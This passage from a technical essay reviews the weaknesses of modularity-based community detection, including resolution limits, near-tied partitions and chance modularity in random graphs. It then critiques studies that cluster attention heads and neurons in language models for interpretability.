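|---|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast | 1,079 | 9 ($Q$ = 0.740) | 57 ($Q$ = 0.677) |
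| Gene regulation in *E. coli* | 519 | 27 (0.752) | 76 (0.662) |
| Electronic circuit | 819 | 11 | 70 (0.640) |
| Social network | 182 | 10 (0.608) | 21 (0.532) |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 2,345 | 4 (0.402) | 15 (0.361) |

This does not prove that the smaller groups are the real ones. Newman had warned against cutting out part of a network and analysing it alone, because the cut changes the nodes' degrees and the second search then maximises the wrong quantity. Cutting also lowers $L$, which lowers the resolution limit, so we should expect smaller groups. But Fortunato and Barthélemy checked that each smaller group has more internal links than the null model predicts for the full network. The groups are therefore modules by modularity's definition, even though the partition with the highest modularity does not include them.

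The problem is worse in larger networks. An earlier analysis divided Amazon's network of products that customers buy together, which has 2.46 million links, into 1,684 communities. Fortunato and Barthélemy estimated that over 95% of these communities had fewer than $\sqrt{2L}$ links, or about 2,200, so almost all needed further inspection.

### Adjusting the resolution

The usual remedy is a resolution parameter $\gamma$, which multiplies the null model's prediction:

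$$Q_\gamma = \frac{1}{2L}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \gamma\,\frac{k_i k_j}{2L}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

Two groups now merge only if $l_{AB} > \gamma\, d_A d_B/2L$. Ordinary modularity has $\gamma = 1$, and larger values produce smaller groups. In the ring of 30 five-node cliques, a $\gamma$ slightly above $30/22 \approx 1.36$ keeps the cliques separate. In the ring of 300, $\gamma$ must exceed 13.6, so a value that works on one graph may fail on a larger graph with identical communities. *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach* (Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues, 2007) showed that changing $\gamma$ only moves the limit, and that there is no known principle for choosing its value in advance.

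Tuning might still be good enough if all the communities were about the same size. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, showed what goes wrong if they are not. Their example has two small cliques and one large group whose nodes link to each other at random, with a single link between each pair of the three. To keep the cliques apart, $\gamma$ must be high:

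$$\gamma > \frac{2L}{\left(m(m-1)+2\right)^2}$$

To keep the large group whole, $\gamma$ must be low. Links in a random group fall unevenly, so some division into halves has fewer links across it than the null model predicts. If the large group has $L_S$ links and a share $\alpha$ of them crosses the best such division, the group stays in one piece only if

$$\gamma < \frac{2\alpha L}{L_S}$$

Suppose the cliques have 13 nodes each and the large group has 400 nodes with about 100 links each. Then $L$ is about 20,160, $L_S$ is 20,000 and $\alpha$ is about 0.42. Keeping the cliques separate requires $\gamma$ above 1.6, while keeping the large group whole requires $\gamma$ below about 0.85. No value satisfies both conditions, and maximizing ordinary modularity ($\gamma = 1$) merges the cliques and splits the large group. For cliques of this size, Lancichinetti and Fortunato found that the conflict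 begins once the large group has about 230 nodes.

They then tested artificial networks of 10,000 nodes with known communities of 10 to 1,000 nodes. The communities were easy to see, with only 10% or 30% of each node's links leaving its community. At every value of $\gamma$, maximizing modularity still misplaced at least about 10% of the nodes. The resulting partitions had higher modularity than the correct ones, so the search had not failed. An analyst can't repair such a result by looking for smaller groups inside the large ones, because some groups need splitting and others need joining.

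Another option is to limit the size of the communities directly. Silva, Aref and colleagues (2026), in *Heuristic and exact modularity optimization with size-constrained communities*, add a penalty to Leiden for communities outside a chosen size range. They tested it on artificial networks of 128 nodes split into two equal communities. Ordinary Leiden often reached a higher modularity, but the constrained version recovered the true communities much better when they were reasonably distinct. The method requires knowing roughly how large the communities should be, which nobody knows for the modules of a language model, if it has any.

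### A fixed density threshold

The Constant Potts Model (CPM) removes the null model altogether. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011) proposed it in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*. In its usual form, the score to maximise is

$$H = \sum_c \left[e_c - \gamma\,\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2}\right]$$

where $e_c$ is the number of links inside community $c$ and $n_c$ is its number of nodes. Each pair of nodes in a community costs $\gamma$, and each link earns 1. Two communities should therefore merge if the share of possible links between them that actually exist is greater than $\gamma$. Two neighbouring five-node cliques have one link out of 25 possible ones, a density of 0.04. Any $\gamma$ between 0.04 and 1 keeps them apart, in a ring of 30 or of 30 million, because $L$ does not appear in the formula.

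Traag and colleagues also defined "free of the resolution limit" precisely. If any subset of the communities in a graph's best partition is analysed as a separate graph, those same communities must be the best partition of that graph. Modularity fails this test. It merges two neighbouring cliques in the ring of 30, but when the pair is analysed alone, the null model predicts 10.5 links between them and modularity separates them. CPM passes, and Traag and colleagues argue that few other sensible scores can.

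The analyst still has to choose $\gamma$, and Traag and colleagues say they do not address how to find a meaningful value. In their tests, they calculated it from the known communities, and CPM did better than Infomap, a leading method without a resolution parameter. Lancichinetti and Fortunato reproduced this result but attributed it to the communities being similar in size. When sizes ranged from 10 to 1,000 nodes, CPM failed even with its best $\gamma$, while Infomap found the correct partition.

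A single density threshold can't work for a graph that contains both small, dense communities and large, sparse ones. If each node in a community of 1,000 has 20 links to other members, the community's density is 0.02. A $\gamma$ low enough to keep this community together also merges the five-node cliques, because the density of links between them is 0.04.

Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Similarity-Weighted Leiden-CPM Clustering of a 7.4-Million-Node Biomedical Citation Graph*, shows how much the choice matters in practice. The study ran Leiden with CPM on 7.4 million articles and the citations between them:

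| $\gamma$ | Groups of two or more articles | Largest group | Articles in such a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 6,074 | 56,437 | 93.6% |
| 0.01 | 180,361 | 2,545 | 87.5% |
| 0.05 | 357,527 | 543 | 75.9% |
| 0.5 | 331,284 | 67 | 13.4% |

Some of the group sizes came from the setting $\gamma$ rather than from the natural size of research topics. An article with one link to a group of $n_c$ articles changes the score by $1 - \gamma n_c$ when it joins, so sparse groups stop growing at about $1/\gamma$ members. At $\gamma = 0.1$, 301,044 groups had exactly 10 articles and only 3,160 had 11. At $\gamma = 0.075$, 150,041 groups had exactly 14 and only 335 had 15.

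CPM is also sensitive to the units of the link weights. Multiplying every weight by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\gamma$ by that constant. Modularity doesn't change, because $A_{ij}$, $k_i$ and $L$ are all multiplied by the same constant. When Mohasel Arjomandi weighted the citations by the similarity of the articles, the average weight was 0.23. With $\gamma$ still at 0.05, the share of articles in groups fell from 75.5% to 26.9%. Dividing the weights by their average raised it to 69.0%. In a graph of a language model, the weights could be EAP attribution scores, whose scale depends on whether the analyst measures behaviour by logit difference or KL divergence. The same $\gamma$ could then produce different groups from the same model.

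## Near-tied partitions and modules found in random graphs

After settling on a resolution, an analyst usually chooses the partition with the highest score, but a great many others may score almost as well while grouping the nodes differently. A random graph also has a highest-scoring partition, and its modularity can be high enough that an analyst could mistake the partition for real structure.

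### Near-ties in the ring of cliques

In the ring of 30 five-node cliques, modularity is highest when every group consists of two neighbouring cliques. This can be done in two ways, by pairing clique 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on, or by pairing 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on, up to 30 with 1. Both partitions have a modularity of 0.8879.

Many other partitions come close. Merging two single cliques puts one more link inside a group, which adds 1/330 to the score, and the null model takes back 2/900. Each merged pair is therefore worth only 0.0008:

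| Groups | Number of such partitions | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 15 pairs | 2 | 0.8879 |
| 14 pairs and 2 single cliques | 225 | 0.8871 |
| 13 pairs and 4 single cliques | 4,200 | 0.8863 |
| 30 single cliques (the correct answer) | 1 | 0.8758 |

The middle rows have so many arrangements because their single cliques don't have to be next to each other. In total, the ring has 1,860,498 partitions made up only of single cliques and neighbouring pairs, all scoring within 1.4% of the maximum.

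### Measuring how far two partitions agree

Near-ties would be harmless if the partitions were nearly the same. A common way to check is the adjusted Rand index, which looks at pairs of nodes. Let $n_A$ be the number of pairs that partition $A$ puts in the same group, $n_B$ the number for partition $B$, $n_{AB}$ the number that both put together, and $N$ the number of all pairs. Then

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{n_{AB} - n_A n_B/N}{\tfrac{1}{2}(n_A + n_B) - n_A n_B/N}$$

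The term $n_A n_B/N$ is the agreement we would expect if the groups kept their sizes but had random members. Identical partitions score 1, and unrelated ones score 0 on average.

The ring has 150 nodes, which form 11,175 pairs. Each of the two best partitions puts 675 pairs together. They share the 300 pairs that lie inside cliques, compared with about 41 shared pairs expected by chance. The index is therefore $(300-41)/(675-41) = 0.41$. The correction for chance matters a lot because the two partitions match on 93% of all pairs, mostly pairs that both keep apart.

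The two best partitions each have an index of 0.60 with the correct one, so they resemble it more than they resemble each other.

### Why near-ties multiply

The ring is an artificial case, but *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) showed that any network made of many weakly connected groups has the same problem. If the network has $k$ groups with similar total degrees, each group's total degree is about $2L/k$. By the formula for merging two groups, a wrong merger then lowers $Q$ by at most $2/k^2$, which is 0.005 for 20 groups.

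The number of ways to merge groups grows much faster than the penalty shrinks. If the groups form a chain, each of the $k-1$ connections between neighbours can be inside a merged group or between two groups, which gives $2^{k-1}$ partitions. If every group has links to every other, the count is the $k$th Bell number, the number of ways to divide $k$ things into sets. For 20 groups, the two counts are 524,288 and about $5 \times 10^{13}$.

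These counts include some very poor partitions, such as the one that merges everything into one module and scores 0. But Good and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the number of partitions of a ring of cliques that score within 10% of the maximum, and it still grows exponentially. For 30 cliques the bound is 32,768, far below the 1.86 million partitions above.

Competing partitions have even closer scores in networks with modules inside modules. Suppose the best partition has one module made of subgroups $a$ and $b$, and another made of $c$ and $d$. If the four subgroups have equal degrees, regrouping them as $a$ with $c$ and $b$ with $d$ changes the score only through the number of links between paired subgroups. In a network of 1,000 links, with 12 links between the subgroups in each original pair and 10 in each new pair, the regrouping lowers the score by $(24-20)/1000 = 0.004$.

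So the best partition becomes harder to identify as a network becomes more modular, contrary to what most users would expect. Earlier researchers had reported that modular networks have a clear peak in modularity. Good and colleagues reply that both findings are true. The near-ties are a minute fraction of all possible partitions, so there is a peak, but its top is wide and has no obvious highest point. This also explains how many fast algorithms can reach high scores on the same network and return different groups.

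They then used the metabolic networks of three bacteria to test the more hopeful possibility that high-scoring partitions disagree only about small modules. The network of *Treponema pallidum* has 482 nodes and 1,223 links. They collected high-scoring partitions with simulated annealing and measured the distance between each pair by the variation of information, which is the number of bits needed to identify a node's group in one partition when its group in the other is known, added up in both directions. (For the two best partitions of the ring it is 2 bits.) They then kept the nine largest modules of each partition and merged the rest into one group. This would have removed most of the distance if the disagreement had been about small modules, but the distance fell by only 0.05%. Almost half of the distance came from the two largest modules.

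Running one algorithm repeatedly can hide this. On the same network, the average module density of Louvain's partitions had a standard deviation of 0.095, compared with 0.223 for simulated annealing. If 100 runs of Louvain agree, part of the agreement may come from the way Louvain searches.

Good and colleagues expect modularity to work well on small networks with a few separate modules. Dense weighted graphs, such as the graph of a transformer's components, are harder. Some of them avoid the resolution limit because their many weak links between groups match what the null model predicts, but they also have the most ways to combine groups.

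### Combining many partitions

If no single partition is trustworthy, an analyst can look for what many of them have in common. Consensus clustering does this in three steps:

1. Run the algorithm many times with different random seeds.
2. For every two nodes, record the share of runs that put them in the same group.
3. Treat these shares as the link weights of a new graph, usually after dropping the low ones, and divide that graph into groups.

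This can work well in the ring of 30 cliques. If the runs return the two best partitions equally often, nodes in the same clique are grouped together in every run, and nodes in neighbouring cliques are grouped together in half of them. A cut-off above 0.5 then recovers the 30 cliques, even though no single run found them.

Averaging partitions can also fail badly. In the ring of 300 cliques, the best partitions put five neighbouring cliques in each group, and there are five ways to place the boundaries. Each pair of adjacent cliques shares a group in four of the five partitions, or 80% of the time. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore keeps every adjacent pair linked, and an analyst who takes the connected pieces as groups gets one group of all 1,500 nodes.

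The consensus also depends on which partitions are sampled. If a search always settles on the same pairing, the consensus will contain that pairing. Good and colleagues favour combining partitions but warn that this requires an unbiased sample, which is difficult to draw from an exponential number of candidates. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018) compared 16 methods on how well they predict missing links and describe the observed ones. A method based on a consensus of high-modularity partitions did poorly on both.

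*Constrained Enumeration Reveals Hidden Optima and Precision-Dependent Degeneracy in Modularity-Based Community Detection* (Morea, 2026) uses the same table of shares differently. Its procedure runs Louvain until new partitions become rare, then separates the nodes into a stable core, whose members nearly always stay together, and a "fuzzy" remainder. It keeps the core fixed and tries every possible assignment of the fuzzy nodes.

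On a noisy ring of 50 cliques and on a real network of European research collaborations, this search found many high-scoring partitions that the Louvain runs had missed. Some scored higher than the average of those runs, which is an easy benchmark to beat, though Morea reports that the search could also exceed their best score. The search can't correct an error that all the runs share, because that error becomes part of the fixed core.

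Morea also rounded the link weights of the collaboration network to two or three decimals. Many partitions tied exactly for first place with two decimals, while using three broke some of the ties and produced a ranking. The scores differed by only around 0.00001, so the choice of a single best partition may depend on digits that the data don't support. Attribution scores for the edges of a language model are estimated from a sample of prompts, so their third decimal is unlikely to mean much.

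### High modularity by chance

All of these examples had real groups. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral asked how high modularity can be in a graph with no real groups.

A random graph with 200 nodes, in which each pair is linked with probability 0.02, has about 400 links. If we divide the nodes at random into seven equal groups, each group will contain about 8 links. But there are more than $10^{150}$ ways to make such a division, and a few of them will put far more links inside groups. Guimerà and colleagues calculate that the best one typically has about 36 links in each group. That puts 63% of all links inside groups, compared with the one in seven expected by chance, so the modularity is about $0.63 - 0.14 = 0.49$. Under the usual rule that a modularity above 0.3 or 0.4 indicates modules, this random graph would clearly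 count as modular.

They also give an approximate formula for a random graph with $n$ nodes and an average degree of $c$:

$$Q_{\text{random}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\left(\frac{2}{c}\right)^{2/3}$$

The formula gives 0.54 for the same example, slightly more than the direct calculation. It also shows that sparse graphs reach high modularity by chance much more easily than dense ones. A random graph with 144 nodes, the number of attention heads in GPT-2 small, should reach a modularity of about 0.23 with 1,000 edges and about 0.51 with 300. An analyst who prunes a graph to its strongest edges will therefore see modularity rise even if the remaining edges are random.

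Random networks with a few highly connected hubs also have high modularity. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* gives another estimate, which accounts for the degree distribution.

Modularity also depends on network size. Good and colleagues show that the maximum of $Q$ approaches 1 as a network gains more modules of the same size, so a higher score in a larger network doesn't mean that its modules are more distinct. Blondel and colleagues had found a modularity of at least 0.984 in a web graph with 118 million nodes.

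We need to compare $Q$ with its value in random graphs that have the same degrees, as Guimerà and colleagues recommend, but passing this check is weaker evidence of real modules than it seems. Consider 1,000 nodes in a circle, each linked to the two nearest nodes on either side. Cutting the circle into 25 stretches of 40 nodes gives a modularity of 0.92, compared with about 0.59 for a random graph of the same size and average degree. The difference is highly significant, yet the circle has no natural boundaries. Moving every boundary along by one node gives the same score, so 40 different partitions are exactly tied.

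The test shows that the links are not random, but not whether these particular groups are the right ones. Peixoto (2021) stresses this limitation in a critical review of community detection.

### Groups that leave too little trace

The opposite error is also possible, because a network can have real groups that its links don't reveal. Researchers usually study this with the stochastic block model, which generates random networks with known groups. It assigns each node to a group, then links each pair of nodes with a probability that depends only on their groups.

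Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011), in *Phase transition in the detection of modules in sparse networks*, analysed the case of $q$ groups of equal size in a large network of $n$ nodes. Two nodes in the same group have a link with probability $c_{\text{in}}/n$, and two nodes in different groups with probability $c_{\text{out}}/n$. If the average degree is $c$, efficient algorithms can recover the groups, at least partly, when

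$$|c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}| > q\sqrt{c}$$

The square root comes from the random noise in guessing a node's group from the nodes $k$ steps away. There are about $c^k$ such nodes, so the noise is about $\sqrt{c^k}$. Each link passes on only a fraction $\lambda = (c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})/qc$ of the information about group membership, so the total signal is about $c^k\lambda^k$. The signal-to-noise ratio is then $(\lambda\sqrt{c})^k$, which grows with distance only if $\lambda\sqrt{c} > 1$, which is the condition above.

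Groups can be strong and still fall below the detectability threshold. Suppose there are two groups, and each node has on average 2.25 links to its own group and 0.75 to the other. Then $c = 3$, $c_{\text{in}} = 4.5$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 1.5$. The difference $c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$ is 3, which is below the threshold of $2\sqrt{3} \approx 3.46$. In a large network, no algorithm can then identify the groups better than guessing, even though nodes have on average three times as many links inside their group as outside it.

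No method can succeed below the threshold when there are two groups. The same is true for three or four groups if the average degree is large enough, according to *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026). Ghandali (2026) explains in *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold* that with five or more groups, there is a range below the threshold where an exhaustive search over all partitions would work but nobody knows a fast algorithm. Decelle and colleagues thought this range was too narrow to matter much in practice for groups with more links inside than between them.

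The threshold is easier to exceed in dense networks. With two groups and an average degree of 100, the groups are detectable if nodes have, on average, more than 55 links to their own group and fewer than 45 to the other. The threshold applies to very large random networks with unweighted links, so we can't use it directly for a graph of a few hundred attention heads. But it means that finding no groups is poor evidence that none exist, especially after heavy pruning.

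Algorithms that search for the best division return an answer on either side of the threshold. Decelle and colleagues note that splitting a completely random graph into the two halves with the fewest links between them creates the illusion of two groups. Their method instead calculates the probability that each node belongs to each group. These probabilities are equal in a graph without detectable groups.

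### Describing a network or explaining it

Peixoto connects these problems by distinguishing descriptive from inferential methods. Descriptive methods, of which modularity maximisation is the best known, look for a division that scores well by some chosen standard, such as having many links inside groups. Inferential methods start from a model of how the network's links arose and infer which groups the evidence supports. Peixoto suggests that a task needs an inferential method if its conclusions would be less useful should the network turn out to be completely random.

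The stochastic block model can serve this purpose when we run it in reverse, from the links back to the groups. It needs some protection against finding too many groups, because extra groups always let the model fit the links at least as well. One solution is to choose the groups with the shortest description length:

$$\text{description length} = \text{bits to state the groups} + \text{bits to state the links, given the groups}$$

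Groups shorten the description of the links, because we can say that links are common in some places and rare in others. But we also have to state each node's group, so using groups is justified only if the total description gets shorter.

A simple version of the calculation, with one density of links inside groups and another between them, settles the question that modularity got wrong in the ring of 30 cliques:

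| Groups | Bits for the groups | Bits for the links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,140 | 2,140 |
| 15 pairs of cliques | 586 | 828 | 1,414 |
| 30 cliques | 736 | 294 | 1,030 |

Without groups, we have to specify which 330 of the 11,175 possible pairs of nodes are linked. If we know the cliques, we only have to specify the 30 links between them, because all 300 possible links inside the cliques exist. Merging the cliques into pairs shortens the description of the groups by 150 bits but lengthens the description of the links by 534 bits.

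The same calculation rejects the seven groups in the random graph of 200 nodes. Describing the graph's links takes about 2,820 bits without groups and about 2,430 with them, but stating each node's group takes another 560, for a total of about 2,990. A division that shortened the description of the links was available only because there were so many divisions to choose from, and specifying which one was chosen takes more bits than it saves.

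*Community detection in networks* (Newman, 2016) showed that modularity maximisation and statistical inference are closer than this comparison suggests. With the right resolution parameter, maximising modularity is equivalent to finding the most likely groups under a block model in which all groups are statistically similar. Anyone who maximises modularity is therefore making an assumption about how the network arose, perhaps unknowingly. That assumption fits poorly when communities vary widely in size, and Lancichinetti and Fortunato found that modularity goes wrong on such networks. The equivalence also doesn't protect against groups that arise by chance. Maximum likelihood scores only how well the groups account for the links, so in the random graph it would favour the seven groups, which save 390 bits.

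Inferential methods also have weaknesses. Good and colleagues point out that partitions can be nearly tied in likelihood too, and that several likelihood-based methods have a resolution limit. Block models also define a group more broadly than most people define a module, because a group's members link to the rest of the network in similar ways but may have few links to one another.

### One network, several good partitions

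The standard example of this last problem is the Karate Club network, which records friendships among 34 members of a club that later split into two factions. Researchers have long treated the factions as the correct answer and judged algorithms by whether they find them. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, scored many two-group partitions under a stochastic block model and found two separate peaks in the scores. The lower peak matches the factions, while the higher one divides the members into leaders, who have many links, and followers, who have few.

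A variant of the model that allows for differences in degree scores the factions higher. It looks like the better model because the original study recorded who joined which faction. Peel and colleagues point out that we would think otherwise if the study had recorded who the club's officers were instead. Decelle and colleagues found the same two solutions. When they allowed four groups, the best partition split each faction into well-connected and less-connected members. Both patterns are therefore in the network at once, and averaging them in a consensus would only blur them.

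A faction is an example of metadata, a label that comes from outside the network. When an algorithm's groups don't match the metadata, Peel and colleagues list four possible reasons:

- The labels have nothing to do with the network's links.
- The labels and the groups capture different aspects of its structure.
- The network has no detectable groups.
- The algorithm did badly.

Many researchers have scored circuit-discovery methods against a circuit that people found by hand, such as the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. If the two circuits don't match, the method may be wrong, or the model may have more than one good circuit.

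Peel and colleagues also proved two general results. The first is that the links of a network never determine a unique correct partition, because different processes with different groups can produce exactly the same network. This is less damaging than it sounds. A process without any groups could produce the ring of cliques, but this is extremely unlikely, and a method that weighs probabilities can take that into account.

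The second is a "no free lunch" theorem. Averaged over all possible community-detection problems, every algorithm is equally accurate, so an algorithm that does better on some problems must do worse on others. Peixoto argues that some methods can still be better than others in practice. The average gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, and in nearly all of them the network has no meaningful relation to its supposed groups, so doing badly on those doesn't matter. Peel and colleagues themselves conclude that an algorithm can beat the others on a restricted class of networks if its assumptions suit that class. The theorem does rule out choosing a method for language models just because it worked well on social networks.

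### When a descriptive partition is enough

Many researchers would disagree that every partition needs a statistical model. In *Community detection in networks*, Fortunato and Hric (2016) call community detection an ill-defined problem, with no universal definition of a community and no agreed way to validate an algorithm. Pozo Montaño and Taboh reviewed surveys of the field from 2013 to 2024 and found that the surveys don't agree on how to classify the methods. In *Different approaches to community detection*, Rosvall, Delvenne and colleagues (2017) argue that people look for communities for different reasons and should choose an algorithm that suits their purpose.

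Some uses of a partition don't depend on whether its groups are real. An engineer who spreads a large computation over several processors wants equal shares of work and little communication between processors. A partition that achieves this is useful even if the network is random and many other partitions would do equally well. Peixoto accepts such uses and objects only when people treat the groups as a discovery about the network.

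Interpretability researchers sometimes divide a graph of several hundred features into groups simply to fit it on a screen, and the groups are good enough if they make the graph easier to read. They may also claim that one of the groups is a mechanism in the model, but that claim would fail if the same algorithm produced equally convincing groups after the graph's edges were shuffled.

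## Community detection applied to language models

Researchers clustered small neural networks before they turned to language models. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper et al., 2021) treated neurons as nodes and the sizes of the weights between them as link strengths. It divided this graph with spectral clustering, which looks for groups with weak links between them, and found that many trained networks split more cleanly than copies with shuffled weights. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan et al., 2021) found that some such groups were unusually important to the network's performance compared with random sets of neurons.

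Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, applied Louvain and Leiden to GPT-2 small. Their nodes were about 300,000 sparse-autoencoder features from its 12 layers, and their links measured how closely features in neighbouring layers were active together. Many communities were chains with one feature per layer. One ran through six layers, and all its features related to panic, fear or distress. Probably the residual stream carried one piece of information through the layers, and each layer's autoencoder encoded it again. Grouping these features makes sense, but the group doesn't compute anything. Balcells and colleagues also found that the correlation between two features only weakly predicted how much ablating the earlier one changed the later one.

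### Heads that focus on the same texts

Components that are active together may be working together, or they may only be responding to the same input. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) tried to tell these cases apart by clustering heads by their activity and then ablating the clusters. Two of the three models Xu tested, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, are dense, meaning that every component runs on every token. The third, OLMoE-1B-7B, is a mixture of experts. Each layer has 64 small MLP blocks, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

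Xu's procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on 2,000 texts and record the largest attention weight that each head gives to any one token. A high value means that the head is focused on something.
2. Mark each head as "on" for the half of the texts where this value is above the head's own median, and as "off" for the rest.
3. Fit a model that predicts each head's state from the states of all the others (a pairwise Ising model, which comes from physics). The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how much head $j$ adds to the prediction of head $i$.
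4. Use the absolute couplings as link weights and divide the heads into $k$ groups by spectral clustering, with $k$ between 4 and 12.

This leaves two choices, the value of $k$ and the group to ablate. Xu made both with the help of labels from earlier work, which classify heads by the position they attend to, such as the previous token. The chosen $k$ was the one whose groups agreed best with the labels, and the chosen group had the highest value of

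$$\text{purity} \times \text{isolation} \times \text{size factor}$$

Purity is the share of a group's labelled heads that have the group's most common label. Isolation is the average coupling between heads inside the group divided by their average coupling to heads outside it. So although the clustering itself uses no labels, both choices favour groups that resemble known head types. Passing an ablation test with such a group is weak evidence about the other groups in the same partition.

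Xu set the outputs of each chosen group to zero, did the same to five random groups of equal size, and compared the changes in loss, which is $-\ln$ of the probability that the model gives to the correct token:

| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss | Random groups | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic copying | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | +1.8 |
| Pythia, synthetic copying | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | +2.1 |
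| OLMo, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | +36.4 |
| Pythia, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | +2.0 |
| OLMoE, natural text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −5.6 |

All four groups in the dense models passed, but some of the evidence is weak. Five random groups give only a rough estimate of how large an effect can arise by chance. If the effects of random groups follow a normal distribution, about one random group in twelve would score at least as far above five others as OLMo's group did on the copying task. OLMo also got only 1% of the copying prompts right before any ablation, so it had little copying ability to lose.

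The difference for OLMo on natural text was much larger, at 36 standard deviations, but some of it may come from the chosen group's position in the model. Accuracy fell from 27.8% to 10.4%, while all five random groups slightly improved the loss. However, all ten heads in the chosen group are in the first two layers, where every later layer can read their output, while the random groups came from anywhere in the model. On the copying task, where the random groups came from the same layers as the chosen ones, the differences were only about 2 standard deviations. Xu adds that the OLMo number is so large partly because the five random groups happened to have very similar effects.

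Pythia's natural-text group barely changed the loss, but it lowered the correct token's logit by 3.0, which is 52.5 standard deviations more than the random groups did. Xu recommends this logit as the main measure and suggests that later layers partly rebuild what the group contributed. There is a simpler possibility. The loss is

$$\ln\sum_t e^{z_t} - z_{\text{correct}}$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$. If $z_{\text{correct}}$ fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by only 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. The ablation must therefore have lowered the competing logits by nearly as much, and subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change any probability. The drop in accuracy, from 27.9% to 21.1%, is better evidence that this group matters.

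The groups also depend heavily on the text. Xu compared partitions of the same model on synthetic and natural text and found an adjusted Rand index between 0.00 and 0.15, which is little more agreement than expected by chance.

### A signal above chance and a group that fails

Clustering OLMoE's heads on natural text gave groups that barely matched the labels (adjusted Rand index 0.006). Xu suspected that heads behave differently depending on which experts the router chooses, and that pooling all the texts cancels these patterns out. Xu then split the texts into four sets by their routing and clustered the heads separately in each. In one set of 637 texts, the index was 0.191.

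The best of four attempts tends to look good by luck, so Xu also split the texts at random ten times and kept the best of the four sets each time. The random splits averaged 0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.035. The real split scored 3.05 standard deviations above that average.

The most isolated group in that set had 22 heads across 8 layers. Ablating it lowered the loss by 0.65 on the 637 texts and by 1.25 on the remaining texts, far more than ablating random groups did. Ablating a circuit that the model relied on should have raised the loss. Xu concludes that these heads mostly add noise to the predictions.

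The comparison with the null model tested whether the clustering as a whole agreed with the labels better than chance, not whether this group did, and only 2 of the 22 heads had a label. A partition can be significantly better than random even if one of its groups is useless.

The failure is not entirely clear. On the 637 texts, ablation lowered the correct token's logit by 1.52. Xu lists this as another effect in the wrong direction, but a lower logit counts as damage by the study's own criteria. Xu also tested only zero ablation, one way of splitting by route and one mixture-of-experts model, so the study does not establish that clustering fails on these models in general.

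Xu found a similar mismatch during training between heads' attention patterns and the effects of ablating them. When OLMo had seen 2 billion tokens, the heads that would later attend to the first token of a text did not yet do so, but ablating them already reduced accuracy. In Pythia, after 1 billion tokens, the previous-token heads attended strongly to the previous token, but ablating them did no damage.

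### Neurons that matter for the same predictions

A graph of co-active heads includes heads whose activity makes no difference to the output. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, avoided much of this problem by linking neurons that affect the same predictions. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated how much every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B contributed to the model's top next token $\hat{y}$:

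$$a_j = \left|\, h_j \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h_j} \right|$$

Here $h_j$ is the neuron's activation. The formula estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero, the same way EAP estimates the effect of patching an edge. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked pairs that appeared together more often than would be expected from their individual frequencies. Each link's weight is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the pair exceeds this expectation. They dropped links with weights below 8.

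Shilov and colleagues divided the graph with Leiden and the Constant Potts Model, which scores groups against a fixed density threshold $\gamma$. The weights are z-scores, so at $\gamma = 256$ a group of neurons adds to the score only if its average z-score is above 256, counting missing links as zero. They ran Leiden at six values of $\gamma$ from 32 to 1,024, pooled the results, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They left out 17 "always on" neurons that were among the top five in their layer on more than a fifth of prompts.

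They then tested the communities on ten million new prompts. For a community $C$ and a set of layers $S$, they measured the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions after three ablations:

- Necessity: zeroing the neurons of $C$ in $S$ must change the predictions by at least 0.7.
- Sufficiency: zeroing all other MLP neurons in $S$, apart from the always-on ones, must change them by at most 0.2.
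- Layer necessity: zeroing all the MLP neurons in $S$ apart from the always-on ones must change them by at least 0.7. Without this condition, a community could pass the sufficiency test in layers that don't matter.

If the model is certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.7 means that token's probability falls to 50%, and a divergence of 0.2 means it falls to 82%.

A prompt counts as "explained" if at least one community passes all three tests in at least one layer. This is a much weaker claim than the word suggests, because all the attention heads keep working, as do the MLP neurons in every layer outside $S$. The community explains only what one or more layers contribute to a prediction.

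By this standard, the communities from the best single resolution, $\gamma = 256$, explained 5.7% of prompts. Pooling all six resolutions raised this to 10.3%, and using fourteen added less than 0.1 percentage points. We would expect pooling to help if useful groups differ in density, because no single threshold could then find them all. Requiring one community to explain at least four layers reduced coverage to 8.7%, and requiring twelve reduced it to 3.3%.

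### How much coverage comes from chance

Shilov and colleagues tested each community on every prompt where at least one of the community's neurons ranked among the top five in its layer, and they tried many combinations of layers. Each prompt therefore had many chances to count as explained, and some communities would pass by luck or because they happened to contain one very influential neuron.

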